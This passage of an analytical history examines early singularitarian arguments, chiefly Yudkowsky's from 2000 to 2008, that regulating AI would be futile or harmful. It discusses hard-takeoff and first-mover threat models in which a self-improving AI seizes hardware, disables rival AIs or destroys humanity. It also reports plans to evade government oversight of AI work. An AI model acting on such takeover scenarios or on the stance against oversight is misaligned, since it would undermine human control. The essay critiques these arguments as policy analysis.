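# Early singularitarian arguments that regulating AI would be futile or harmful

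## The singularitarians and the call to give up AI research

The early singularitarians, who expected machines to overtake human intelligence, wrote most of their arguments against regulating AI between 2000 and 2015. They held that governments could not control this transition, or would make it more dangerous by trying. They thought AI was dangerous, and several thought it might end the human species, but they opposed regulation anyway, partly out of political conviction and partly because of what they believed about computers and the people who program them. Some have since reversed themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays supply many of the arguments, drew wide press attention in 2023 for demanding a halt to advanced AI development, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. These reversals raise the question of which old premises were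 wrong from the start, which went out of date as computing changed, and which still hold.

### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

The singularitarians came out of an older circle centred in California, the Extropians. Max More, a philosopher who had studied at Oxford, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, with one co-editor and a print run of 50. An email list followed in 1991, a conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. These dates come from *The Extropian Creed* (2000) by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had worked with one of the members and wrote about the group with both fondness and alarm. Extropians were transhumanists who wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, through life extension, machine intelligence and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). According to Goertzel, their politics made them unusual.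 The great majority were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish government entirely or nearly so, and their published doctrine ruled out socialist Extropians. Max More presided over the movement's formal organisation, the Extropy Institute.

Yudkowsky was 19 when he started his own mailing list in April 1999. In its charter, *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the Extropians list as its parent and repeated three complaints about that list: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many bad posts. He wanted the new list, which admitted members by approval, to bring researchers together with "Internet tycoons" and to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Anyone who wanted to debate whether a given future was desirable in principle had to do so on the Extropians list.

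Another mailing list, SL4, carried its first message on 6 February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person could contemplate without alarm, and its members discussed superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its declared purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". When the institute gained tax-exempt status in 2001, Yudkowsky's announcement, which the Foresight Institute published as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gave its long-term aim as bringing about the Singularity itself. The founders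 were arguing against the regulation of something they intended to build, which is a reason to check their premises carefully but doesn't make any of them false.

Yudkowsky was open about the movement's politics. On 1 January 2000 he announced a plan for reaching the Singularity in a message to the Extropians, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). His signature included the words "Voting for Libertarians". The same day, in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he traced the movement back to anarchocapitalism, the doctrine that markets and private contracts should replace the state, and before that to libertarian science fiction. He wrote that everyone in this tradition despised Luddites and "their interminable regulations". He then conceded that an intellectual heritage isn't an argument, and went on to give arguments, which deserve to be answered on their merits.

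### What they expected to happen

According to a passage on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Mark Plus invented the word "singularitarian", and Yudkowsky asked him for ownership of it and redefined it to require activism. The *Principles* define a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and who works to that end. Safety was not part of that definition but entered soon afterwards, as the institute began to press other AI projects to think about it. The word is most useful in this later sense, meaning someone who wants the Singularity to happen safely and works to bring it about.

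The Singularity is the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The name goes back to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that his forecasts of technology failed at the point where minds better than his own would appear. On this view, people can no more predict what follows the Singularity than a dog could have predicted human history.

The singularitarians' preferred route to the singularity was a seed AI, an AI that starts below human level and repeatedly improves its own design. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described how the program would use each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again, until it had passed human ability. His best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that stored what it knew as rules of thumb, some of which rewrote other rules. One rewriting turned "investigate extreme cases" into "investigate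 cases close to extremes". Many rewritten rules crashed, and the program discarded them and carried on. Yudkowsky granted that Eurisko had no general intelligence, which made it a weak precedent. He nevertheless set 2010 as the target for a working seed AI and thought 2005 would be better.

If the loop ran fast enough, the result would be a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI too fast for institutions to respond. In the glossary to the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) put the time at days or hours. A few weeks later, in *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to SL4, Yudkowsky (2001) tightened the definition. The AI must have begun a climb in intelligence that needs no significant further human input and does not stop until it is well beyond the human level; editing its own code is not enough. This expectation shaped what the singularitarians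 wrote about law. A hard takeoff would leave a legislature no time to study a human-level machine and pass a statute, so every safeguard would have to be in place before the climb began.

Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI built to have stable, benevolent goals. He thought it prudent to assume that nobody could forcibly restrain a mind far above the human level, so he made safety depend entirely on the AI's goals. Later writers usually speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most mental tasks. A seed AI would pass through that stage, perhaps briefly.

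### Joy's proposal

In April 2000, *Wired* published Bill Joy's (2000) essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, which gave the singularitarians something definite to oppose. Joy was hard to dismiss as an outsider, since he was chief scientist and co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had earlier written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He said his unease began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or fuse with them.

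Joy compared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Building those weapons took rare materials, closely guarded information or large installations, mostly under government control. The newer technologies need none of that. Companies develop them for profit, and Joy expected that knowledge alone would soon be enough to misuse them, which would put mass destruction "within the reach of individuals or small groups". Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a robot or engineered organism might also copy itself many times. He expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day, enough for a robot with human-level intelligence.

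Joy considered two ways to escape the danger and rejected both. Emigration into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might well follow those who left. Technological shields, such as the artificial immune system for the biosphere that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed, might harm what they were meant to protect. That left relinquishment, the proposal that humanity give up developing certain technologies altogether. Joy described it as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

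Joy's precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. The United States had reasoned that such weapons take great effort to invent but are easy to copy, so the inventor ends up arming its enemies. Two treaties, of 1972 and 1993, extended the renunciation to other countries and to chemical weapons. Joy wanted a similar but far larger verification system for the new technologies, covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to open their work to scrutiny in exchange for new protections for their trade secrets. Scientists would take an oath like the Hippocratic one and report colleagues who broke it. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He did not specify which lines of AI research would have to stop.

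Joy's account of the danger weakens the case for his remedy, and his opponents could accept nearly all of it and use it to argue against the remedy. He admitted that inspectors after 1945 had an easier task, because nuclear tests are conspicuous and radioactivity is easy to measure. Ideas, by contrast, need no mining or refining and anyone can copy them, so "once they are out, they are out." If a small group needs only knowledge to do harm, it is hard to say what an inspector should look for. Joy called verification a difficult but "not an unsolvable" problem, and offered little to show that it could be solved.

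The first reactions were less considered. By 14 March a thread titled "Luddites are everywhere!" was running on the Extropians list, where one member found it a little sad to meet such an attitude in the heart of Silicon Valley. Joy had in fact written that he was not a Luddite. More (2000), in *Re: Luddites are everywhere!*, answered that he had not yet read Joy's piece and offered to pass criticisms on to him through a private email list they shared. More and Kurzweil later published proper replies, and Yudkowsky devoted a section of *Creating Friendly AI* to relinquishment, with Joy as the named target.

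### Relinquishment and regulation, futility and harm

Regulation differs from relinquishment in that it allows AI development under legal conditions, such as a licence or a safety test. Joy did not ask for regulation, and in a footnote on nanotechnology he called the prospect of depending on government regulation alone "not a comforting thought".

An argument can show that relinquishment would fail without showing that regulation would. Suppose one country requires every company that trains a large AI system to let inspectors test it first, and a programmer in another country ignores the rule and builds a system at home. Relinquishment has then failed completely, because its aim was that nobody should ever build such a thing. The testing rule misses the programmer's system, but it still prevents the accidents that tests catch at the companies. The programmer is an objection to the testing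 rule only if a single untested system could do as much damage as all the others together. Someone who expects a hard takeoff will assume this, but someone who expects slower progress need not.

The opponents of government action also argued that rules would be futile, because developers would ignore them, evade them or finish before they came into force. They argued too that rules would be harmful, making AI more dangerous. These two charges are easy to conflate, but taken strictly they are in tension. A rule must bind someone to make AI more dangerous, because a rule that binds nobody has hardly any effect on who builds AI or how.

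Regulating AI could be both futile and harmful if the rules bind careful developers but miss careless ones. In 2001, Yudkowsky argued roughly this about a ban. He thought it would cripple open academic work on Friendly AI while handing the lead to "noncompliant nations or factions". This argument assumes that careless developers would escape the rules, which could turn out to be false. If all developers need the same scarce and visible resource, a government that controls it can reach the careless ones too.

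### Five premises

Five factual premises do most of the work in these arguments.

1. A few people with cheap hardware can build advanced AI. Yudkowsky put a single chip in March 2001 at about a billion operations per second, doubling every couple of years, and expected AI to come within reach of defiant states, then of factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short survey of positions up to 2015, includes John McGinnis's remark of 2010 that AGI research fits in a garage while nuclear weapons need a substantial infrastructure. It also includes a dissenter, Matthew Scherer, who argued in 2015 that AI might be open to regulation after all because governments and large corporations were becoming so prominent in it. The current word for the computing power used to train or run an AI is compute, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. Compute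 governance means steering AI development by monitoring or limiting access to chips and data centres, and it has little to work with if this premise is true.

2. Nobody can contain software once it exists. Joy's point about ideas applies with more force to a finished program, which anyone who holds a copy can copy again. The modern test case is the open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download and run. Most is at stake with frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time.

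3. Restricted research hides or moves abroad. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky proposed to keep both options open for his own project. If this holds, a national law changes the address of the work and little else.

4. Regulators are too slow or too ignorant. Slowness would make rules futile. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued in 2012, according to LessWrong, that some startling achievement might have to come first before governments acted, and that human-level AI could then arrive sooner than a treaty. Ignorance is a worry about harm, since officials who misunderstand the technology may enforce the wrong safeguards.

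5. Rules backfire. Even a law that an informed government passes in good time may put the wrong people in front. Kaushal and Nolan made the point in 2015 in terms of speed: a project willing to skirt the rules gains time on every project that keeps them. They did not conclude that governments should stay out, and proposed public money for AGI projects that met set criteria, possibly on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

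## Yudkowsky's case against regulating AI, 2000 to 2008

Yudkowsky himself argued for most of these premises in three texts over eight years. In 2000 he treated regulation as an obstacle that his own project might have to get around. In 2001 he argued that it would not be good policy for anybody. By 2008 he had a general account of which strategies can work against a danger like AI, including conditions under which legislation would help. As his hostility to government faded, his case against regulation relied increasingly on two technical claims: that an AI could jump far past human ability almost at once, and that nobody could stop computers from getting more powerful.

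### A race with nanotechnology

Yudkowsky built *The Plan to Singularity* around a deadline. He thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race, through warfare, and that a smarter-than-human AI was the best hope of preventing this, so AI had to come first. The target of 2010 was his guess at how long the world had, and he said it was not the most likely date for success. He allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly, but thought nobody could count on having until 2020.

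On these assumptions, even a well-informed law would raise the risk of extinction if it delayed AI by three years and left nanotechnology alone. But the argument depends on the date, and neither seed AI nor nanotechnological weapons had appeared by the end of 2010.

Yudkowsky treated regulation as a practical nuisance. He wrote that Singularitarians should "emotionally accept the possibility of government interference", oppose attempts to regulate AI, and evade the regulations if opposition failed. He did not expect a complete and enforceable ban in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He thought bans on government funding or rules about public disclosure were more likely. A few other laws, which he declined to describe, would be inconvenient enough to drive the project to Australia or, if necessary, to China, so he wanted backups of all its materials in several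 offshore locations. He also wanted the project to be ready to go underground if there were a total ban. Contributors would then send in their code anonymously, using the encryption program PGP, and there would be no central office to close.

The preparations to leave might also help prevent a ban. Yudkowsky saw "some slight chance" that legislators would not pass one if they could see that it would merely move the project overseas and harm American industry. This is an early version of the claim that restricted research moves abroad. It shows that Yudkowsky, who would have been among those moving, intended to go, but not that a project could emigrate with its contributors, money and access to hardware intact.

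Access to hardware was a weak point in Yudkowsky's plan. He had earlier meant to run the finished AI on thousands of ordinary computers across the Internet. He dropped that idea largely because it would have exposed the project to regulation and public protest, and decided to rent supercomputers instead. He listed, among the conditions for an easy path to the Singularity, supercomputer vendors who would "either believe or turn a blind eye" when the time came to run the final program. The plan's decisive step therefore depended on the consent of a few identifiable companies, and a government that wanted to stop it could have started by contacting them.

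He also hoped to keep the subject out of politics, and thought that if the Singularity could arrive without ever becoming a question of public policy, "maybe" it should. He considered the deep questions about it to be engineering questions, and would not have trusted them to a government, his own institute's board, a democracy of singularitarians or a "planetary plebiscite". He feared engineers' mistakes less than what would follow once people saw the matter as political. Yet in the same passage he described the decision as morally charged and philosophically controversial. That description fits a political question, and calling it an engineering question gives the decision to engineers without changing what is being decided.

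### An industry first, then a private team

Yudkowsky's plan fits badly with the idea that a few people with cheap hardware can build advanced AI. He wrote that a private effort would probably be too slow and that "it'll take an industry". He considered a true mind too complex for any single project with realistic funding. He proposed to release the core of the software as open source, so that anyone could read and improve the code, and to win over companies by offering AI first as a tool for writing and debugging programs. He put information technology at half of American capital spending, so he expected a real saving there to attract a great deal of commercial development. He quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who had said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky hoped that another 0.3 Manhattan projects and one Eric Drexler, the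 role he wanted for himself, would now be enough.

Yudkowsky relied on Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power every couple of years, and noted its "little-known adjunct", that the capital needed to build a chip factory keeps doubling too. Manufacturers could afford the next factory only if customers kept buying, and he worried that people were starting to wonder whether they needed the fastest new machine. Supercomputers depended on the same factories because they increasingly consisted of thousands of ordinary Pentium processors, so a slump in desktop sales would slow progress in supercomputers as well.

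In 2000 Yudkowsky thought that the growth of computing depended on continued industry spending and that singularitarians should help protect it. Within eighteen months he was treating that growth as unstoppable. He also did not draw the obvious inference that factories which keep getting more expensive will probably end up with fewer owners.

After founding the Singularity Institute in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to the plan declaring much of it obsolete. He wrote that creating an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute no longer planned to work in the open. Instead, a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources, but he kept the older strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder. His premise that a small team might be enough was a revised estimate,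 and he cited no working program or measurement to support it.

### Compute against skill

In June 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky explained why growing computing power mattered for policy. Nobody knew how much computing power an AI needs, he wrote, and the answer probably depends on how clever its builders are. With more computing power, less clever builders can manage. He therefore imagined a line marking the skill needed to build AI, far above human ability at the time but slowly sinking as computing power grew, and below it a row of peaks representing the best current projects. When the line touches the highest peak, that project builds the first AI. People usually pictured computing power rising to a fixed line instead, with AI arriving once it matched the power of a human brain.

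Yudkowsky took making an AI Friendly to be a problem of architecture and depth of understanding, which faster chips do not make easier. As compute grows, the skill needed to build an AI falls, but the skill needed to work out how to make one Friendly stays the same. As long as building an AI takes more skill than making it Friendly, anyone who can do the first can also do the second. Once building one takes less skill, some people can build an AI but lack the skill to make it safe, and each new generation of chips adds to their number.

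In 2001 Yudkowsky believed that building an AI still took much more ability than making it Friendly. He wrote that anyone who could build one on a Pentium III, a desktop processor of the day, was "vastly smarter than I am" and with luck also knew more about Friendliness. He hoped the same would be true when AI first became barely possible. He therefore advised building Friendly AI as soon as the hardware allowed, before building an AI became easier than making it Friendly.

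Besides cleverness, Yudkowsky also considered in his model how much skill it takes to apply someone else's theory of Friendliness, how much it takes to accept that such a theory is necessary, and how much differences in ability matter compared with differences in funding or luck. If ability matters most, the cleverest projects stay ahead and humanity is safer, "though not safe". If money matters most, the outcome depends on how widely a workable theory has spread among AI researchers.

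Yudkowsky thought a project would lose little time by being careful. Making an AI Friendly should take at most a tenth of the programmer-hours needed to build the rest of it, so differences in talent and funding would matter far more than the delay. This would change if compute became so plentiful that programmers could let AIs evolve, by generating random variations and keeping whatever worked. Friendliness would then be most of the work, and a project that skipped it would finish first. He wrote that humanity might survive ten leading projects under those conditions, but not a hundred. With a single computer a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, or a global network a million times as powerful, somebody might create an AI by accident.

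He repeated the central idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where he listed brute force as one way to wipe out the human species and observed that Moore's Law keeps lowering how brilliant someone must be to use it.

The model gives a good reason to oppose laws that restrict AI research but leave the chip industry alone. Such a law would make things worse even if everyone obeyed it, because research would slow while computers kept improving. By the time AI arrived, less skilled people could build it, and the hardware for a rapid takeoff would already exist. Yudkowsky expected a technophobic public to produce roughly this result.

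On its own, though, the same model is an argument for limiting computers. If compute stopped growing while B was still above F, the dangerous gap would never open. In 2001 Yudkowsky resisted this partly because slower computing might let more dangerous technologies arrive before Friendly AI, but mainly because he thought it could not be done. He wanted anyone who claimed to be able to halt Moore's Law to first rid the planet of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. He described the halt as a worldwide shift away from computing technology. That is a much larger undertaking than restricting only the biggest machines or the newest factories, which he did not consider until later.

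He never estimated how fast the skill line was falling or how high F was, so the model shows which way the danger moves but not whether the lines cross in five years or fifty.

### Asimov laws and the courts

Yudkowsky's 2001 objection to regulation began with the claim that the most advanced AI projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to cope with Friendliness. He wrote that this was the existing force for safety. A committee, or Congress, he argued, would replace the researchers' judgement with whatever it found most plausible. He asked why a committee should be able to solve Friendliness if nobody would expect one to solve AI.

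Yudkowsky was fairly sure what a committee would choose. Nearly every proposal he had heard was for what he called Asimov laws, after Isaac Asimov's science fiction stories, in which robots obey built-in rules against harming people. The proposals would make some feature compulsory, and that feature was always supposed to be unbreakable or impossible to remove. Yudkowsky thought they wrongly assumed that an AI would strive to dominate people, as an ambitious human might. In his view, an AI that had stopped wanting to be Friendly was already a failure, whatever rules its makers had added. His own design depended on the AI being able to examine and revise its goals, so that it could correct its programmers' mistakes. That ability would look like a loophole to a legislator thinking in terms of restraint, and the law might then forbid what he believed made the AI safe.

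Yudkowsky opposed review boards but conceded that one could do some good without understanding Friendliness better than the best researchers, or even the average ones, as long as at least one leading project was less competent than the board. He then asked how much chaos the board would cause by imposing its ideas on all the other projects. But on his own model, the number of projects able to build AI grows as the required skill falls, and the newcomers are less able than the pioneers. The chance that at least one serious project is less competent than the board therefore rises over time, so his objection to boards is strongest early on.

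Yudkowsky also concluded that nobody could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and that a court could verify was being followed. For nanotechnology, the Foresight Institute had proposed that any self-replicating device should encrypt its own blueprint, so that a copying error would scramble the plans and leave no working mutant. An inspector could check for that encryption and, with more trouble, for certain structures in an AI's goal system. But Yudkowsky did not see how anyone could check whether the programmers had deceived themselves when they explained their moral beliefs to the AI, or whether the AI and its makers still wanted the same things. He compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, divided into self-contained parts. Programmers who understood the idea would do so anyway, and the rest would write code that only looked modular.

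That is probably right, but the argument depends heavily on the word "guarantee". Safety laws seldom guarantee anything, but they reduce the number of accidents, and only someone who expects a hard takeoff has reason to think that reduction worthless. The argument also concerns only laws that tell engineers how to design the machine. Yudkowsky preferred informal pressure from other researchers, who could use lists of design features, test problems and performance measures to aid their judgement. A regulator could use the same aids, though Yudkowsky would have objected to letting them replace judgement altogether.

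Yudkowsky didn't want Congress to pass even his own *Creating Friendly AI* into law, partly because official approval of any one theory would bring politics into a science that still had to improve. He also thought that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" works badly as a general principle.

### Who "we" are

Joy had written that "we" must relinquish certain technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. If humanity could decide together not to build AI, he argued, it could also end world hunger, which would be easier. At most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI, while improving chips put the technology within reach of everyone else, including lone hackers.

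Yudkowsky distinguished AI from technologies such as cloning. Opponents of cloning can succeed by keeping it rare, expensive and disreputable, because one secret clone changes little. He called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic", meaning that the first instance may change everything. Relinquishment therefore has to prevent that first instance everywhere and permanently. If it only causes a delay, it gains a few years but lets a state or faction outside the agreement build the technology first.

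Yudkowsky suspected that the proposal kept coming back for psychological reasons. People who treat every risk of extinction as equally unacceptable may prefer a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk, with an alleged 5 per cent chance of facing none, to facing a 20 per cent risk for certain. The first option carries a total risk of about 85 per cent, more than four times that of the second. The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are invented. Someone who gave an international agreement even odds of success, or who thought the private project more likely to fail, would get a different answer.

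Yudkowsky instead wanted "selective support", which meant choosing the technology you would like to see first and speeding it up. He argued that a little support does a little good right away, while campaigners for a law achieve nothing until they have enough political power to pass it. He said this was also the strategy of the Singularity Institute, whose supporters he was addressing.

### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

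The third text is Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), a book that also covers pandemics and other disasters. A draft of the chapter (Yudkowsky 2006) is dated 31 August 2006. The chapter is less combative than the earlier texts. Instead of arguing with Joy, Yudkowsky classifies strategies by how many people have to cooperate.

A unanimous strategy needs everyone's cooperation, so a single defector or small group can defeat it, with catastrophic results. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group to act in a certain way, such as most of a legislature, most voters in a country, or most countries in the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to accomplish a specific task. Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed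 if their supporters have decades and are prepared to give their lives to the cause. He considered local strategies usually the most plausible, since raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing the politics of the world. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green later made a similar distinction in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019).

In technology, speeding up something desirable is a local strategy, slowing down something dangerous is a difficult majoritarian one, and halting it altogether tends to require unanimity. By this reasoning, relinquishment is impossible. Regulation is harder to classify, because whether a law must bind most developers or all of them depends on how much damage one developer can do. Yudkowsky insisted that this was a fact about AI that people could no more choose than the speed of light.

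In the chapter he worked through four cases, which differ in what a single AI can do.

| Powers of the AIs | What has to happen | Prospects for legislation |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect humanity from a few hostile ones | Most AIs must be Friendly | Good: a law that most developers obey may be enough |
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone, and one Friendly AI working with human institutions can hold off any number of hostile ones | Somebody must build one Friendly AI | Not needed, if somebody succeeds |
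| The first AI past some threshold can destroy humanity if hostile, or protect it from all later AIs if Friendly | The very first AI must be Friendly | Poor: one unregulated project decides the outcome |
| One AI can destroy humanity in spite of Friendly AIs, and no AI can stop people from building more | Nobody may ever build a hostile AI | None |

Yudkowsky concedes that regulation could work in the world described in the first row. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, he compares that world to civilisation before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and the rest could do harm but could not destroy everything. Most researchers would not want to build a hostile AI, and if somebody knew how to build a Friendly one, others would copy the method. Legislators could then require researchers to report publicly how they meant to keep their AIs Friendly, or penalise those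 whose AIs caused damage. Some mistakes would slip through, but most AIs would be Friendly, and that would be enough.

Disclosure rules and liability for damages differ from the laws Yudkowsky had attacked in 2001. A disclosure rule does not prescribe how to design a mind, and a court hearing a claim for damages needs to establish only that the damage occurred and who caused it. Neither requires a judge to examine an AI's goal system, so his earlier objection about verification has little force against them. Both would be useless, however, after a disaster that left nobody to read the report or bring the claim.

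Yudkowsky held the view in the third row, which he called the first-mover effect. On this view, the future depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first reaches a key threshold of intelligence. Even a short lead could be enough. In one of his examples, an AI works out how proteins fold three days before its rival and gets nanotechnology six hours before it, which gives it time to disable the rival. He cited humans as a precedent because they had been only slightly ahead of chimpanzees and "wound up with all the technological marbles".

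The first-mover effect makes the task local, because only one group has to succeed, and only once. It also makes the task what Yudkowsky now called a challenge of "extreme difficulty", because that group must get everything right on its first attempt and finish before anyone less careful does. In 2001 he had expected Friendliness to add less than a tenth to the programmers' work. If it adds much more than that, careless projects have a real advantage in speed, and the argument for leaving the race unregulated is less reassuring.

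### Why he expected a jump

Yudkowsky's case depends heavily on the first-mover effect, so his reasons for expecting a sharp jump matter more than what he wrote about politicians. The main one is an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports ground in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The key quantity was k, the average number of further splittings that each splitting of an atom sets off. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, and on 2 December the reactor ran with k at 1.0006. A generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second, so two minutes held 1,200 generations. Since 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is roughly 2, the radiation doubled every two minutes.

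An AI that improves itself might cross the same kind of threshold. If each improvement makes possible 0.9994 further improvements on average, a chain that starts with one improvement ends after about 1,700, but at 1.0006 the chain keeps growing. The builders could therefore see a sudden change even if they had been adding small pieces at a steady rate, as Fermi's physicists did. Yudkowsky added that the speed of a finished AI can't be inferred from the speed of AI research, just as the speed at which neutrons multiply couldn't be inferred from the years it took to build the reactor.

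Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect an AI's abilities to grow suddenly. Human ancestors evolved under fairly steady pressure, he argued, yet at some point their abilities leapt. Human brains are only three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and the prefrontal cortex only six times as large. An AI might also seize a great deal of new hardware once it could take over computers on the Internet. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a bare list of his positions from late 2008, he wrote that an AI's growth would cascade until it neared the limits of its hardware.

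The reactor shows that a smooth process can have a sharp threshold, but not that self-improvement has one, or where it would be. Fermi could measure k and had a theory that predicted it, whereas nobody could measure the corresponding number for an AI. That number might also fall as the easy improvements run out. One reader raised much the same objection in the discussion of *What I Think, If Not Why*, arguing that an ability to improve oneself need not start a cascade. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not do a precise calculation, but he thought sharp jumps were the most probable outcome. He also thought it prudent to assume them, because preparations for sharp jumps would also work if progress were gradual.

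The bridge analogy works for engineering, because an AI that stays Friendly through a sudden jump should also stay Friendly through slow growth. It works less well for choosing between policies, where preparing for the fast case can mean neglecting the slow one. Yudkowsky did say that if no jump happened, it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly, but he had also said that majoritarian strategies take decades. If people wait to see whether AI develops slowly before they start building support for a law, they may run out of time even if it does.

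### The supercomputer question

The 2008 chapter contains a joke that became well known among people who worry about AI, the "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. The joke summarizes the compute-versus-skill model, and Yudkowsky accordingly concluded that any technology that increases computing power is, on balance, bad. Earlier in the chapter, he considered legal control of supercomputers, a remedy he had passed over in 2001.

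In the chapter that Bostrom and Cirkovic published, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not rely on controls on powerful computers to prevent AI, since "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". He would not argue for them either, because the benefit was dubious and the entire AI community would fight them. If a proposal somehow overcame that opposition, he would make no significant effort to stop it. He thought regulators might effectively control a small set of extremely expensive machines, but not computers in general, which were already in wristwatches and dishwashers. Governments can watch over the plutonium and enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, but he thought only missing knowledge stood between the world and dangerous AI, as if cars and ships had been running on uranium before anyone thought of the chain reaction.

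This is a considerable change for someone who had planned to flee to China rather than submit to regulation. Yudkowsky did not expect "the good guys" to need the supercomputers of their day, because he thought Friendly AI depended on understanding. He wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that a well-designed mind should get by with fewer computing operations than a human one. In his view, only people building AI by brute force, without understanding it, would need enormous machines, and they are the danger in the Moore's Law of Mad Science. A limit on the largest computers would therefore mostly restrict the careless. In 2001 he had predicted that restrictions would cripple the careful and favour the rest. That may be true of a ban on research, but by his own later reasoning it is not true of a limit on hardware.

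The remaining objection is that such a limit loses its effect over time. If supercomputers are a thousand times as powerful as laptops and power doubles every 18 months, laptops will reach the supercomputers' current power in about fifteen years. That is a long time to somebody who expects AI by 2010, and it is also long enough to begin a majoritarian strategy. Bill Hibbard was already defending regulation when he and Yudkowsky argued in 2003.

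### The argument premise by premise

The three texts can be combined into a single argument. Yudkowsky never set it out in this form, and his confidence in some parts varied from year to year.

1. Computing power will go on growing, and no government or alliance of governments can stop it. (Essential.)
2. More compute lowers the skill needed to build AI but not the skill needed to make it Friendly.
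3. The necessary hardware is ordinary and widespread, so that more and more people will be able to build AI where no government can find them.
4. There will be a hard takeoff, and the first AI past the threshold will be able to destroy humanity or protect it. (Essential.)
5. Lawmakers would prescribe the wrong safeguards, and courts could not verify the right ones.
6. Restrictions hold back careful projects more than careless ones.
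7. A careful private project has a fair chance of building a Friendly AI before anyone builds a hostile one.

The first four premises support the claim that regulation would be futile, because sooner or later somebody outside the law can build an AI, and one is enough. The claim that regulation would be harmful rests on the risk of wrong safeguards and restrictions on the wrong people. Only the last premise offers an alternative to regulation. Yudkowsky's later reversal suggests that he lost faith in that premise. According to the profile *Eliezer Yudkowsky* in the You On AI Field Guide, he came to doubt that anyone could solve the problem in the time available.

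Without a hard takeoff, a lone hacker would be like other criminals, able to do damage but not to end the world, and legislators could amend a mistaken law after the first accident. Yudkowsky accepted most of this in 2008, when he described what legislation could do if the first AI were not catastrophic by itself. The worry about bad safeguards would still apply, but it would be an argument for better laws.

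If the growth of computing can instead be controlled, the skill needed to build AI would stop falling, and people working at home may never be able to build it. Only the owners of the largest machines could then do so. A strategy that needs all of them to cooperate is still unanimous in Yudkowsky's sense, but it requires agreement from only a handful of companies and governments rather than from everyone with a laptop.

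The prospect of a hard takeoff makes regulation look hopeless if anyone can build an AI in secret, because a single AI could kill everyone. But if a government can find every project capable of building one, that same danger is the strongest reason it could have to stop them.

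## The case that bans push research underground or to rival states

Yudkowsky's objection to bans relied on a hard takeoff, in which a single outlaw project decides everything, but other futurists objected without assuming one. Ray Kurzweil and Max More expected terrorists and other people with few scruples to keep working on AI after a ban. Vernor Vinge expected whichever competitor had no such law to continue, and the law professor John McGinnis feared that hostile states would. On these views, a ban would mainly change who builds AI, and Kurzweil, More and McGinnis thought the change would be for the worse.

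### Kurzweil and More on going underground

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the danger but not the remedy, and wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against sceptics who doubted that self-replicating machines were feasible. He argued that no government could cancel nanotechnology, because many projects with different goals are pursuing it and the long trend towards smaller components leads there anyway. For support he quoted Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had written that modern technology is a single system, so society cannot throw out the bad parts and keep the good ones. Progress in medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics and computer science, and on a rich economy to supply the equipment. Kurzweil agreed that the parts could not be separated but, unlike Kaczynski, thought that technology as a whole was worth having.

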